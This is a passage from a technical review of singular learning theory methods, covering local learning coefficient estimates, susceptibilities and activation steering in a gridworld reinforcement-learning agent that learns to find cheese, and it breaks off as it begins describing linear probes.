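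The result also depends on the sampler's settings, and Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important. The table shows the effect of step size for a regret of w², where it is easy to calculate and the right answer is 0.5. It assumes nβ = 1,000, exact gradients and no pull towards w*.

| Step size | Expected estimate at step 1,000 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
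| 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.002 | Still growing | Grows without limit |

With tiny steps, the sampler is still close to w* after 1,000 steps, and the estimate is far too low. Lau and colleagues advise lengthening the run until the loss levels off, since even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. With large steps, the estimate stays too high however long the run. Elliott and colleagues list this bias as an open problem because nobody has worked out how large it is for neural networks. Gradually shrinking the steps removes it in theory, but the proofs rely on conditions that most networks don't meet.

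The pull towards w* introduces another error. If regret rises as cw² in some direction, that direction should add 1/2 to the coefficient whatever the value of c. Elliott and colleagues set the strength of the pull to 200. In the simplest form of the sampler, the direction then adds 1,000c / (2,000c + 200), which is 0.45 when c = 1 but only 0.045 when c = 0.01. The estimate therefore almost ignores directions in which regret rises slowly. A weaker pull would reduce this error but might let the sampler reach other solutions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varies only the sampler's settings for one trained model and finds a log-linear relationship between the strength of the pull and the estimate.

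Elliott and colleagues had to choose settings that avoided three failures. With a weak pull toward w*, small steps and a high nβ, the sampler can find better policies than the one it started from, which in effect trains the agent further and can make the estimate negative. With a weak pull, large steps and a low nβ, the sampler moves to policies no better than a generic one. With a strong pull and a low nβ, it stays so close to w* that noise obscures the rise in regret.

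The second failure is worse in reinforcement learning because regret has a ceiling, unlike the usual loss in supervised learning. No episode in the gridworld returns more than 1, so regret can't rise by more than 1. With nβ = 1,000, no estimate can exceed 1,000, whatever the true coefficient. An estimate of 330 means that the sampled networks had, on average, 0.33 more regret than the trained one. At α = 0.6, that is nearly as much as the corner policy's entire regret of 0.373, but the LLC is defined in terms of vanishingly small rises. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing solutions under the same settings than as values of λ. Lau and colleagues treat their results for image classifiers the same way.

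### From Bayesian learning to gradient training

The free energy formula describes a distribution over all possible weights, but training follows a single path, moving only to nearby weights at each step. Elliott and colleagues call the precise relationship between the two an open challenge. Lau and colleagues note that the LLC's role in favouring some solutions over others is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it applies to gradient training too.

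*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) proposes that each sudden change during training may have a corresponding transition in the posterior. From this hypothesis, Elliott and colleagues predict that an agent's regret should fall in steps separated by plateaus, and that the LLC should rise at each step.

The formula can predict the order and direction of transitions, but not when they will happen. The illustration gave n* = 5,800, but Elliott and colleagues trained on 9,600 parallel environments at every gradient step. If n counted episodes, the switch to the cheese policy would come during the first step. In the training run they describe in most detail, the network still followed the corner policy after 2,000 steps, or roughly 19 million episodes. The critical size also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the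 ranking of policies unchanged but multiplies ΔG by ten, which reduces n* to about 400.

The theory also may not apply to the corner policy. The formula assumes that both solutions are local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers regret. But if the cheese is directly to the mouse's right, even a slightly higher chance of stepping right improves the return. The corner policy is a local minimum only if every small change to the weights that produces this improvement does at least as much harm elsewhere. If it isn't a local minimum, the plateau may have a simpler explanation. The mouse almost never steps right, so it rarely discovers that doing so improves the return, and training is slow whatever the posterior looks like.

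Experiments in supervised learning suggest that gradient training is sensitive to this geometry. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, repeating each experiment five times. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images, even though training loss reached zero in most cases. In *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used the LLC to divide a language model's training into stages, which they connected to changes in its behaviour and internal structure. Neither result shows that gradient training follows the posterior, since other theories could also explain why it tends to find flatter solutions.

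### What one number reveals about an algorithm

The LLC can distinguish networks that no behavioural record could. If two networks of the same design have exactly the same policy but different LLCs, their weights must produce that policy differently, because merely swapping or rescaling neurons leaves the LLC unchanged. In practice, this inference holds only if the gap between the estimates is larger than the sampling error and the sampler's settings suit both networks.

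A lower coefficient doesn't mean a simpler algorithm in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose single parameter w, between 0 and 1, blends two functions:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x).

Let f₁ return its input unchanged, and let f₂ be a random lookup table. A short program can compute f₁, while f₂ needs a long list. Yet f₁ has a coefficient of 1/2 and f₂ a coefficient of 1/16, because w⁸ barely changes when w is near 0. The LLC measures how precisely the parameters of this particular model must be set, so a different model could reverse the order. Lau and colleagues included the example partly in response to Skalse, who had objected that a bias towards low coefficients can't by itself explain why neural networks learn simple functions. They accept the point, but think that having a low coefficient and having a short program may be related in real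 networks, where the weights act more like a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions.

For the mouse, a higher LLC after a transition would therefore be evidence that the new policy needs more precisely set weights. It wouldn't show whether the network compares two positions or recalls stored answers, or whether the mouse is trying to reach the cheese. The LLC also depends on the mix of levels used to calculate regret, because a change to the weights that ruins the agent's behaviour only in levels outside the mix doesn't increase regret.

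A single total also can't show which part of the network is complex. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures the complexity of one component at a time by varying its weights while holding the others fixed. The paper uses this method on a small language model to follow how its attention heads, the components that move information between words, take on different roles during training. Elliott and colleagues propose measuring the layers of an agent's network in the same way. They also propose measuring susceptibilities, which track how the complexity of one part responds to a small change in the training distribution.

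## Performance and complexity measured during training

An LLC estimate measures a network's complexity at one point in training. Researchers can repeat the estimate throughout training to check whether complexity rises as regret falls, and whether it ever changes while the agent's score stays the same.

### Earlier work on supervised learning

Researchers first compared scores with internal measures in networks that learn from labelled examples. One well-known case is grokking, in which a network soon gets every training example right, but its accuracy on new examples stays low until a sudden jump much later. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. It found that the trained network represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies and adds them with trigonometric identities.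 The researchers then removed those frequencies from the network's output at different points in training and measured how much worse it did on the training examples. The harm grew over thousands of training steps while performance on new examples was still poor, which showed that the network was coming to rely on the general method long before its test score improved.

Nanda and colleagues had to know the algorithm already to build this measure, whereas the LLC doesn't require that knowledge. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the LLC alongside test loss, behaviour and internal structure in two settings, language modelling and linear regression on examples in the input. It reports a link between the LLC and the other changes, which it describes as preliminary evidence. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*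 (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers on the second task. Some first learned a general method and then switched to one specialised for the tasks in their training data. Carroll and colleagues explained the switch as a trade of greater complexity for lower loss, the tradeoff described by the free energy formula.

### Twenty-five mice

Elliott and colleagues looked for this trade-off in reinforcement learning, using the open grid with the mouse and the cheese. Their network receives the grid as a small image with separate markers for walls, mouse and cheese. It has 15 convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by three ordinary layers that produce the probabilities of the four actions.

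The agent was trained with REINFORCE, one of the simplest learning rules for policies. After a batch of episodes, the rule makes each action more likely in proportion to the discounted reward that followed it. In this version, an episode in which the mouse never finds the cheese has no effect on the weights. Each update used 614,400 steps, and a full run had 8,138 updates, or about five billion steps.

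The November 2026 version of the paper reports 25 runs that differ only in their random seed, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. In 23 of them, the mouse went through all three phases: the coin-flip policy, the corner policy and the cheese policy. Elliott and colleagues picked these settings to get as many such runs as possible, so the result doesn't show that the sequence is common. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse always skipped the corner policy. A few runs included an extra phase in which the mouse had learned three of the four directions. For example, it would go up, down and left to reach the cheese, but never right.

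Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC at six points in each phase and averaged the middle four. The table shows their averages and two columns calculated from the policy definitions and the sampler's settings.

| Phase | Regret of the policy | Mean LLC estimate | Highest estimate possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, coin-flip | 0.513 | 28.4 | 351 |
| 2, corner | 0.373 | 126.2 | 490 |
| 3, cheese | 0 | 328.7 | 864 |

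Regret falls in two steps and the LLC rises in two steps, as the theory predicts. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases".

Some of the rise in the LLC could be an artefact, because regret can increase more from a good policy than from a bad one. A mouse that never finds the cheese has a regret of 0.864 under these settings. The coin-flip policy already has a regret of 0.513, so changing its weights can add at most 0.351, which limits the estimate to 351. The limit for the cheese policy is 864. But the estimates also rise as a share of their limits, from 8% in phase 1 to 26% in phase 2 and 38% in phase 3, so the limits alone can't explain the stepwise rise.

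Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC has a linear relationship with regret, since measuring it would then add no information. In the table, the LLC rises by about 70 for each 0.1 drop in regret at the first transition, and by about 54 at the second. They made the same comparison within each of the 23 runs, and the rates differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.0001).

This rules out a linear relationship between the LLC and regret, but the LLC could still depend only on regret, because some curve will fit any three points at which the LLC rises as regret falls. The changes in the LLC within a phase, while regret is nearly constant, are better evidence that it does not depend only on regret.

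The LLC was also compared with the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which takes much less computation to measure. The norm rose steadily from about 70 to 77 during training, with no steps at the transitions, so the LLC isn't just an indirect measure of how large the weights are.

The result also depends a little on the 15% cutoff that Elliott and colleagues used to decide whether a network was following a policy. Cutoffs from 8% to 16% made little difference to the LLC estimates in phases 2 and 3. Cutoffs above 16% caused the method to detect phase 2 too early.

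### Other explanations for the steps

Plateaus in an agent's score don't have to come from a trade-off between regret and complexity. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RL Perceptron*, analysed a much simpler agent with a single layer of weights. It makes a series of two-way choices and, in one version of the task, gets a reward only if all 12 are correct. Suppose that training steadily improves its chance of making each choice correctly:

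| Chance that each choice is correct | Chance of a reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 28% |

The score hardly changes at first and then climbs quickly, although the agent improves steadily throughout. Patel and colleagues show that two numbers are enough to describe its progress, and neither involves a jump between competing solutions. The gridworld is different because the mouse settles into a recognisable policy on each plateau, though a shortage of useful rewards could still affect how long each plateau lasts.

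The timing of the transitions provides some evidence about this. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of updates before the mouse switches from the coin-flip policy to the corner policy:

updates ≈ 176 + 459α + 12/(1 − γ).

It explained 87% of the variation between runs, with errors of up to 30%. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 delays the switch by about 1,080 updates, which is consistent with the free energy formula. When the cheese is in the corner, the coin-flip policy is worse only because it is slow, and being slow lowers the return less when γ is close to 1. The corner policy then has a smaller advantage, so it should need more data to replace the coin-flip policy.

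The effect of α is harder to reconcile with the theory. Raising α from 0.47 to 0.68 delays the switch by about 96 updates. But at γ = 0.98, the same change increases the corner policy's advantage in regret from 0.124 to 0.149, because the corner policy finds randomly placed cheese more often than the coin-flip policy does. If the gap in complexity stays the same, the free energy formula predicts an earlier switch.

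The learning rule may explain the delay. A mouse following the coin-flip policy always eventually reaches cheese in the corner, but reaches randomly placed cheese only about 8% of the time. Since episodes without a reward don't change the weights, a higher α leaves fewer episodes to learn from. Under the coin-flip policy, about 57% of episodes end in a reward at α = 0.47, compared with about 37% at α = 0.68. The opposing staircases therefore support the theory's prediction about the direction of each transition, but they are weak evidence that the trade-off the theory describes causes them.

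### The same phases with different settings

The January version used slightly different settings and got very different values for phase 3.

| | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| γ | 0.975 | 0.98 |
| Mean LLC, phase 1 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Mean LLC, phase 2 | 106.8 | 126.2 |
| Mean LLC, phase 3 | 561.5 | 328.7 |

The phases occur in the same order in both versions, but the cheese policy looks five times as complex as the corner policy in the January version and less than three times as complex in the November version.

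In theory, changing α from 0.6 to 0.68 should not affect the LLC of a given optimal network. Total regret is α times the regret on random levels plus (1 − α) times the regret on corner levels, so the change multiplies the first part by 1.13 and the second by 0.8. The new total stays between 0.8 and 1.13 times the old one, and a change bounded by constant multiples in this way doesn't affect the LLC. However, the networks came from different training runs, and the January network also received the mouse's previous action as an input, which the later description of the network omits. Either difference could have led training to a solution with a different LLC.

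The estimates may also reflect the sampler's behaviour more than the true coefficient. In the January estimate for phase 3, the sampled networks had, on average, 0.56 more regret than the trained one. Under the January settings, the corner policy's regret is about 0.41 and the coin-flip policy's is about 0.56. The sampler was supposed to measure what happens very close to a nearly perfect policy, but the networks it visited performed, on average, about as badly as the coin-flip policy.

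The ranking of the phases is more trustworthy than the values, since it held in both set-ups.

### Measuring only where both policies are perfect

All the estimates so far used the training mix of levels, where the three policies already differ in average regret. In the January version, Elliott and colleagues also took 23 networks trained with α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975 and re-estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the top-left corner. The corner policy and the cheese policy both have zero regret on these levels, so regret can't distinguish them.

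| Phase | Regret on corner levels (γ = 0.98) | Mean LLC on corner levels | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, coin-flip | 0.068 | 44.6 | 5.8 |
| 2, corner | 0 | 102.5 | 34.1 |
| 3, cheese | 0 | 245.7 | 149.2 |

The mean LLC more than doubles between phases 2 and 3, even though regret stays at zero. This is the clearest evidence that regret alone doesn't determine the LLC.

The difference has a plausible explanation. A network that follows the cheese policy probably works out where the cheese is before every move. A small change to its weights could make it misjudge the position and go the wrong way, even when the cheese is in the corner. On the same levels, a network that always heads for the corner could misjudge the cheese's position and still arrive by a shortest path. Testing this explanation would require looking at how each network computes its moves, which the experiment doesn't do.

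The wide spread in phase 3 makes the result much less useful for judging a single network. The paper calls the spreads variances but writes them with the symbol for a standard deviation. If they are standard deviations and the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, the best dividing line between the phases is around 129, and about 22% of the estimates from each phase would fall on the wrong side of it. With the full mix of levels, this error was about 6% in an intermediate version of the paper that used the November settings, and close to zero in the January version.

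Elliott and colleagues gave this test less prominence as they revised the paper. In the January version, they presented it as a main result and wrote that the LLC detects transitions that are invisible in the loss. They left it out of the abstract in later versions, and in the November version they moved it to an appendix, with plots of individual runs instead of averages. There they write that the change from phase 2 to phase 3 is "frequently visible" as a spike in the LLC or a sudden change in its slope, but that the estimates vary much more within and between runs than those for the full mix. They think better sampler settings might help, but they haven't looked for them.

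"Frequently visible" is also a judgement about plots on which the phases are already marked. The researchers marked them by comparing each network's policy with the ideal ones in all 14,520 states. Someone who had only the corner levels would see a noisy, unmarked curve. Researchers could test how well the method works in that situation by asking people to pick out transitions on unmarked curves, then counting the transitions they find and their false alarms. The November paper doesn't report these counts.

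The test shows that the LLC can reflect a difference between agents that a narrow behavioural test misses, but not that behavioural testing in general would miss it. Ten episodes with the cheese placed at random would almost certainly expose the corner policy. They take a fraction of a second, while a single LLC estimate takes hours and requires access to the weights. The episodes would also show what the mouse does wrong, whereas a rise in the LLC from 102 to 246 shows only that something about the network has changed.

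A more complete record of behaviour on the corner levels might also distinguish the policies, because networks with the same score can differ in the probabilities they assign to equally good moves. Elliott and colleagues compared the LLC with regret, not with those probabilities, so their experiment doesn't show whether someone testing only on the corner levels could have detected the change from the mouse's moves.

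The LLC would be most useful when nobody has thought to test the agent with the cheese in a different place. A developer who saw the LLC jump while the score stayed flat would have a reason to compare agents from before and after the jump on a wider range of levels. They would need to save networks throughout training, because an LLC of 246 means little without an earlier value from the same run.

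## Internal change while the policy stays almost fixed

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott and colleagues study the same mouse and cheese, but break the LLC's single total down by layer and starting state. They argue that this finer measure reveals changes that nobody could find by studying the policy. Their most striking example is the third phase, when the LLC typically falls by about half or more while the mouse keeps taking shortest paths to the cheese.

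### What a susceptibility is

Take one part of the network, such as a layer, and call it C. Take one starting state, s. The susceptibility of C to s describes how the measured complexity of C would respond if slightly more training episodes began from s. It is defined as

χ_C(s) = −Cov(O_C, G_s − G).

Here G is the regret on the training mix, G_s is the regret when every episode starts from s, and O_C is the rise in regret when only C's weights change. The covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together across many networks, which researchers sample from around the trained network with the same noisy procedure that estimates the LLC.

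A covariance can predict how a change in the mix would affect the average of O_C because the sampler favours weights with low regret. If the mix shifted towards s, the sampler would favour weights that do well from s. The average of O_C would fall if those weights tend to have a low O_C, and rise if they tend to have a high one. The same samples serve for all 14,520 states, so there is no need to rerun the sampler with a different mix for each. *Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to interpret small language models, and *Patterning* (2026) describes them as a form of linear response theory, which physicists use to predict how a system reacts to a small disturbance.

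A small push of this kind doesn't change the exact LLC of an optimal network, and neither does raising α from 0.6 to 0.68. A susceptibility therefore describes the regret landscape at the scale the sampler explores, not the exact LLC.

The calculation also differs from an ordinary covariance because it uses two sets of samples, one in which only C's weights vary and one in which all the weights vary. The estimate is the average of O_C × (G − G_s) over the first set, minus the average of O_C over the first set times the average of G − G_s over the second. Suppose that disturbing one layer raises regret by 0.01, while disturbing the whole network raises it by 0.30 on average but by only 0.10 from state s. The first term multiplies two small numbers and comes to roughly 0.0001. The second is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, so the susceptibility is about −0.002. For a layer like this one, a negative value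 mostly means that disturbing the whole network raises the mouse's regret less from s than it does on average. Elliott and colleagues interpret it as a sign that more training on s would make the layer simpler.

### States that stand out in phase 1

In phase 1, when the mouse's moves don't depend on what it sees, the last two layers account for most of the network's complexity, and the convolutional layers explain only 1.2% of the variation in susceptibilities. Even so, the susceptibilities separate states where the cheese is above the mouse, to its left, or both from all other states. Elliott and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already has some latent geometric "understanding" of its environment.

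The environment alone could produce this pattern. A program could take no input and choose among the four moves with fixed probabilities. It can reach the cheese by moving up and left from some states but not from others. Changing the probabilities slightly would affect its return from the first group much more than from most of the second. Its susceptibilities would therefore separate the two groups, even though the program has no information about where anything is.

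More surprisingly, two small groups of states from which the phase 1 policy never reaches the cheese have susceptibilities about four times as large as those of other states without a reward. In one group, the mouse starts in the left column and the cheese is just to the right of the top-left corner. In the other, the mouse starts in the top row and the cheese is just below the corner. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these states help the mouse reach phase 3, so they removed them from training. As a control, they removed the mirror-image states around the bottom-right corner in other runs.

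| States removed | Runs | Reached phase 3 by update 5,000 | Reached phase 3 by the end (update 16,270) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image states | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| The states that stood out | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

This is a large effect for such a small change. About 20 of the 14,520 states fit the description, and at α = 0.6 those states make up less than 0.1% of training episodes. The experiment is good evidence that they speed up learning, though two thirds of the runs reached phase 3 without them.

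This experiment is weaker evidence about the network's internal structure, because the removed states are obviously useful for learning. A mouse that moves up and left ends up in the corner and stays there, with the cheese one step away. If it has a 1% chance of stepping right on each move, it has about a 40% chance of finding the cheese within 50 moves. From most other states, one stray step right doesn't reach the cheese. Removing these states therefore removes some of the easiest opportunities to learn to move right and down. The control doesn't test this explanation, because the mouse doesn't linger near the bottom-right corner. A better control would remove other states where an occasional stray step earns a reward but the susceptibilities are small.

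A tester could also have found these states from behaviour, by adding a little randomness to the mouse's moves and recording where it sometimes got the cheese. Measuring susceptibilities revealed them without anyone having to think of that test.

The breakdown by layer provides information that a record of moves wouldn't. When the mouse enters phase 2 and starts to route through the cheese, the complexity of the convolutional layers rises sharply and overtakes that of the last two layers. One would expect this if the network had begun to use the image, and it shows where in the network the change happened.

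### A special direction in a symmetrical grid

If the cheese is always placed uniformly at random (α = 1), turning the grid by 90 degrees leaves the task unchanged, so nothing in training favours one direction over another. Elliott and colleagues trained 101 networks this way and estimated susceptibilities after 2,000 updates, early in phase 3. They focused on the second fully connected layer, the last one before the action outputs, and on states where the mouse and cheese share a row or column. They called a direction distinguished if the 99th percentile of its susceptibilities was below the 1st percentile for states where the mouse and cheese share neither.

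In 79.2% of the runs, one or two of the four directions met this test, and which ones did varied from run to run. States with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese met it in 21.8% of runs, directly below in 19.8%, and directly to the left and directly above in 29.7% each. The mouse was close to optimal in every direction, so its success rate wouldn't have revealed which ones met the test.

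The starting weights mostly determined the direction. When the researchers retrained networks from two sets of starting weights, varying only the randomness of the episodes, every retrained network had the same distinguished direction as the original. The choice of training episodes could also influence it. When the researchers replaced 20% of the uniform episodes with ones where the mouse started directly to the right of the cheese, that became the only distinguished direction in 60 of 100 runs. Replacing 30% raised this to 77 of 100, compared with around 15% of runs under uniform training.

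To check that the distinction affects how the network works, Elliott and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a network's activations while it runs. They recorded a layer's activations in one state, moved the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse, and recorded them again. They then added a growing multiple of the difference to the original activations until the network's preferred move was no longer towards the cheese. They reasoned that distinguished directions should need a larger multiple if the network handles them with a more specialised routine.

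| Layer steered | Extra multiple needed for distinguished directions | Share of 79 runs where they needed more |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional block 1 | −0.025 | 37% |
| Convolutional block 2 | +0.009 (not significant) | 54% |
| Convolutional block 3 | +0.073 | 68% |
| Fully connected layer 1 | +0.080 | 72% |
| Fully connected layer 2 | +0.076 | 76% |

From the third block onwards, the average effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the first block, the effect is reversed. The effect is less dependable for a single network, since about a quarter of the runs show the opposite effect even in the last layer.

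The last row may not require access to the network's internals. If the researchers recorded the activations after the layer's ReLU step, only a linear layer remains between them and the four outputs, so the steered outputs are a linear combination of the outputs in the two mirrored states. Suppose the best move is e⁶ (about 400) times as likely as the opposite move in one state, and e⁴ (about 55) times as likely in its mirror image. Ignoring the two sideways moves, the preference flips at a multiple of 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second. A tester could calculate both numbers from the exact action probabilities alone. Steering an earlier layer gives stronger evidence of internal structure, because the steered activations still pass through nonlinear layers.

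Elliott and colleagues offer another check, which measures how much regret the sampled networks have in each direction. Early in phase 3, this measure had a rank correlation with the susceptibilities of 0.77 in 20 runs with α = 1, and 0.87 in 30 runs with α = 0.6. But as the worked example showed, the susceptibility estimate already contains almost the same quantity, so a high correlation is expected from the formula. The correlation is therefore stronger evidence that the measurements are repeatable than that the interpretation is correct.

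### Does the network keep its old routine?

When training favours cheese in the corner, the network reaches phase 3 with a different asymmetry. The corner policy already handles the states where the cheese is above the mouse, to its left, or both. At the start of phase 3, these states form one cluster of low susceptibilities, and the newly learned states form another. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network keeps a simple routine from phase 2 for the old states and adds a more complex one for the rest. No test of the mouse's success could distinguish such a network from one with a single routine for every state.

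Their results give this idea mixed support. In runs with α = 0.5, the old directions were harder to steer away from, as the idea predicts. But this was true in nearly all runs, including those where the susceptibilities didn't distinguish these directions. The average difference was 0.25 in the 41 runs where they did and 0.17 in the 63 where they didn't. Elliott and colleagues then tested whether the susceptibilities reflected only one fixed pattern. Early in phase 3, whether a direction was old or new explained 25% of the variation in steering resistance. Adding susceptibilities estimated on uniform levels raised this to 28%, while those estimated on the training mix added nothing significant. The susceptibilities therefore contain only a little extra information about individual networks.

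The clusters also depend on the levels used for sampling. When Elliott and colleagues estimated susceptibilities on uniform levels instead of the training mix, the cluster of old states didn't appear consistently, even in fully trained networks. The sampler may therefore produce part of the pattern. In one representative run, the sampled networks at the start of phase 3 had, on average, 0.475 more regret than the trained one, so many of them had probably lost the cheese policy. If the sampling levels often have cheese in the corner, the sampler would tend to preserve moves up and left, and the old states would look robust whether or not the network had a separate routine for them.

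A direct test compares networks that went through phase 2 with networks that skipped it. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, 79 of 104 runs visited phase 2 and 25 went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. At the end of training, the susceptibilities of the two groups differed clearly (p = 0.00016), and the old states stood out more in runs that had spent longer in phase 2. But those runs also reached phase 3 later, and the clusters fade during phase 3, so the difference may partly reflect time spent in phase 3 rather than a lasting trace of phase 2. At 6,000 updates after each run entered phase 3, the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.15), and the correlation with time spent in phase 2 had weakened from −0.37 to −0.22.

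Steering gave the opposite of the expected result. If the asymmetry were left over from phase 2, runs that had skipped phase 2 should have less of it. They had more:

| | Visited phase 2 | Skipped phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steering needed for the old directions, start of phase 3 | 0.111 | 0.193 |
| The same, end of training | 0.176 | 0.297 |

Elliott and colleagues have no explanation for this. The asymmetry may come from practice. Half the episodes in these runs had the cheese in the corner, so the mouse had to move up and left far more often than down and right, whichever phases it went through. This would explain why runs without a phase 2 also have the asymmetry, but not why theirs is larger. The inherited routine may have existed briefly and then disappeared, or the clusters may just be a temporary effect of a recent transition. Elliott and colleagues conclude that their measurements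 can't distinguish these two readings.

### Simplification within phase 3

During phase 3, the LLC estimate fell in nearly every run Elliott and colleagues examined. They also estimated the trace of the Hessian, which adds up how sharply regret curves upwards across all the weights.

| Training mix | Runs where the LLC fell | Median LLC at the end, as a share of its starting value | Runs where curvature fell | Median curvature at the end, as a share of its starting value |
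|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 30 of 30 | 0.52 | 16 of 30 | 0.87 |
| α = 0.6 | 29 of 30 | 0.36 | 19 of 30 | 0.77 |
| α = 1 | 28 of 28 | 0.27 | 28 of 28 | 0.43 |

Two measures of asymmetry also fell. The clusters of susceptibilities moved closer together, and the regret of the sampled networks became more even across directions. Elliott and colleagues conclude that training keeps simplifying how the weights encode the policy after the policy has settled. The decline also happens at α = 1, where the network has no corner routine to erase, so removing what phase 2 left behind can't be the only cause.

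Calling the decline coordinated is too strong for the curvature, which fell in barely more than half the runs at α = 0.5. When estimated on uniform levels for 20 of the α = 0.6 networks, it fell in only 6. Runs with a larger drop in the LLC didn't tend to have a larger drop in curvature either. The measures do correlate within a run, but so would any two quantities that fall over time. The LLC and both measures of asymmetry also rely on the same kind of sampling, so anything that made the networks more resistant to the sampler's noise could lower all three.

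If the two asymmetry measures were right, the steering difference should have faded as well. It grew instead. By the end of training at α = 1, the original test found a distinguished direction in only 2 of 97 runs, compared with 80 of 101 early in phase 3. Yet the directions that had stood out early were even harder to steer away from at the end:

| When the directions were identified | When the network was steered | Extra multiple needed |
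|---|---|---|
| Early in phase 3 | Early in phase 3 | 0.076 |
| Early in phase 3 | End of training | 0.127 |
| End of training (with a looser test) | End of training | 0.024 (not significant) |

The networks therefore didn't become symmetrical in every respect. Internal measurements, like behavioural tests, can miss a difference. Someone who examined only a finished network's susceptibilities would probably conclude that it treated all directions alike, but steering would show that it didn't.

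### How fixed is a fixed policy?

Whether these changes are invisible in the policy depends on how closely one examines it. The 15% cutoff for phase 3 is fairly loose. A mouse that took a wrong step 15% of the time in every state would be right at the cutoff, with a regret of roughly 0.05. A mouse that was perfect in most states but always went the wrong way in 250 would be within it.

Real networks may be much better than this, but probably not perfect. In the companion paper on the regret landscape, Elliott and colleagues report that with a cutoff below 5% they detected no phases in any run. Those runs had only half as many updates, so the later runs may have come closer to perfect. The network also turns its outputs into probabilities with a softmax function, which never gives any move a probability of exactly zero, so training can always reduce regret a little further by making the best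 move more likely.

Sharper probabilities could lower the LLC estimate without any change in the algorithm. Suppose one network chooses the better of two moves 99.3% of the time and another does so 99.995% of the time. The mouse would collect almost the same return with either. In log-odds, the better move leads by about 5 in the first network and 10 in the second. A disturbance that reduces the lead by 5 would leave the first mouse choosing at random, while the second would still make the right move 99.3% of the time. The second network would therefore have a lower LLC estimate if the sampler disturbed both equally. In the companion paper's runs, the weights kept growing throughout training while the LLC fell, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

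This could also explain why steering disagrees with the other measures. The sampler's settings stay the same throughout training, so its noise is less likely to overturn a larger lead. The steering vector, however, comes from the network's activations and grows with them. If the leads of 6 and 4 in the earlier example doubled to 12 and 8, the steering thresholds would still be 0.6 and 0.4. The difference between directions would remain while the sampling measures fell.

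The paper doesn't test this explanation. Researchers could test it by rescaling the outputs of networks from different points in phase 3 so that the average lead was the same, then estimating the LLC again. If the LLC still fell, sharper probabilities could not be the whole cause. They could also check whether the exact probabilities alone predict which direction is distinguished.

Average performance can't account for the special directions, because the mouse is near optimal in all of them, and a bias in the training mix can't account for them at α = 1. The steering result doesn't depend on one definition of "distinguished", since it held for most of the others the researchers tried. These results show that networks can differ in ways that success rates and regret don't capture, though a complete record of the action probabilities might still reveal those differences.

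### Limits of the method

The LLC theory's restriction on luck also applies to susceptibilities, as does the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient training. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) handles this gap by treating the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a separate small Bayesian model. This gives researchers something definite to measure at each point, but it doesn't show that training moves from one point to the next as a Bayesian learner would.

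Elliott and colleagues list several other limits:

- All the experiments use one small gridworld, where the researchers can calculate regret exactly and examine every starting state. In a larger environment they would have to estimate regret and choose a sample of states.
- The results depend on what the researchers vary and what they measure. Changing the rewards instead of the starting states might reveal different structure.
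- The researchers chose the sampler's settings to give well-behaved LLC estimates, and haven't systematically checked whether the clusters survive other settings.
- They can't tell whether phase 3 evens out the complexity of separate routines, reorganises the weights without making them simpler, or shrinks every measure in proportion.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Training all the networks took about 3,000 GPU hours, and the sampling took about 9,000. Language models are easier in one respect, because each sample needs only the model's predictions on existing text, whereas an agent has to act in its environment before anyone can estimate its regret. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the susceptibilities of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, to decide how much weight to give each training example.

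Choosing training data in this way is a demanding test, because the predicted change either happens or it doesn't. Elliott and colleagues informally tried something similar with the mouse. They used susceptibilities to choose a mix of starting states that should change the distance between the phase 3 clusters, then trained new networks on it. The results weren't clear enough for them to pursue.

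## Representations inside game-playing agents

Susceptibilities can show which layer of a network has become more complex, but not what the layer's activations encode. Researchers studying game-playing agents have looked for specific information in the activations, such as the position of a piece of cheese or the route along which the agent is about to push a box. They usually find it with a probe, then edit the activations to test whether the agent uses it.

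### Probes and interventions

A typical linear probe works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a quantity, such as the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square.
2. They run the agent on many levels, save its activations at each step, and label them afterwards with what the agent went on to do.
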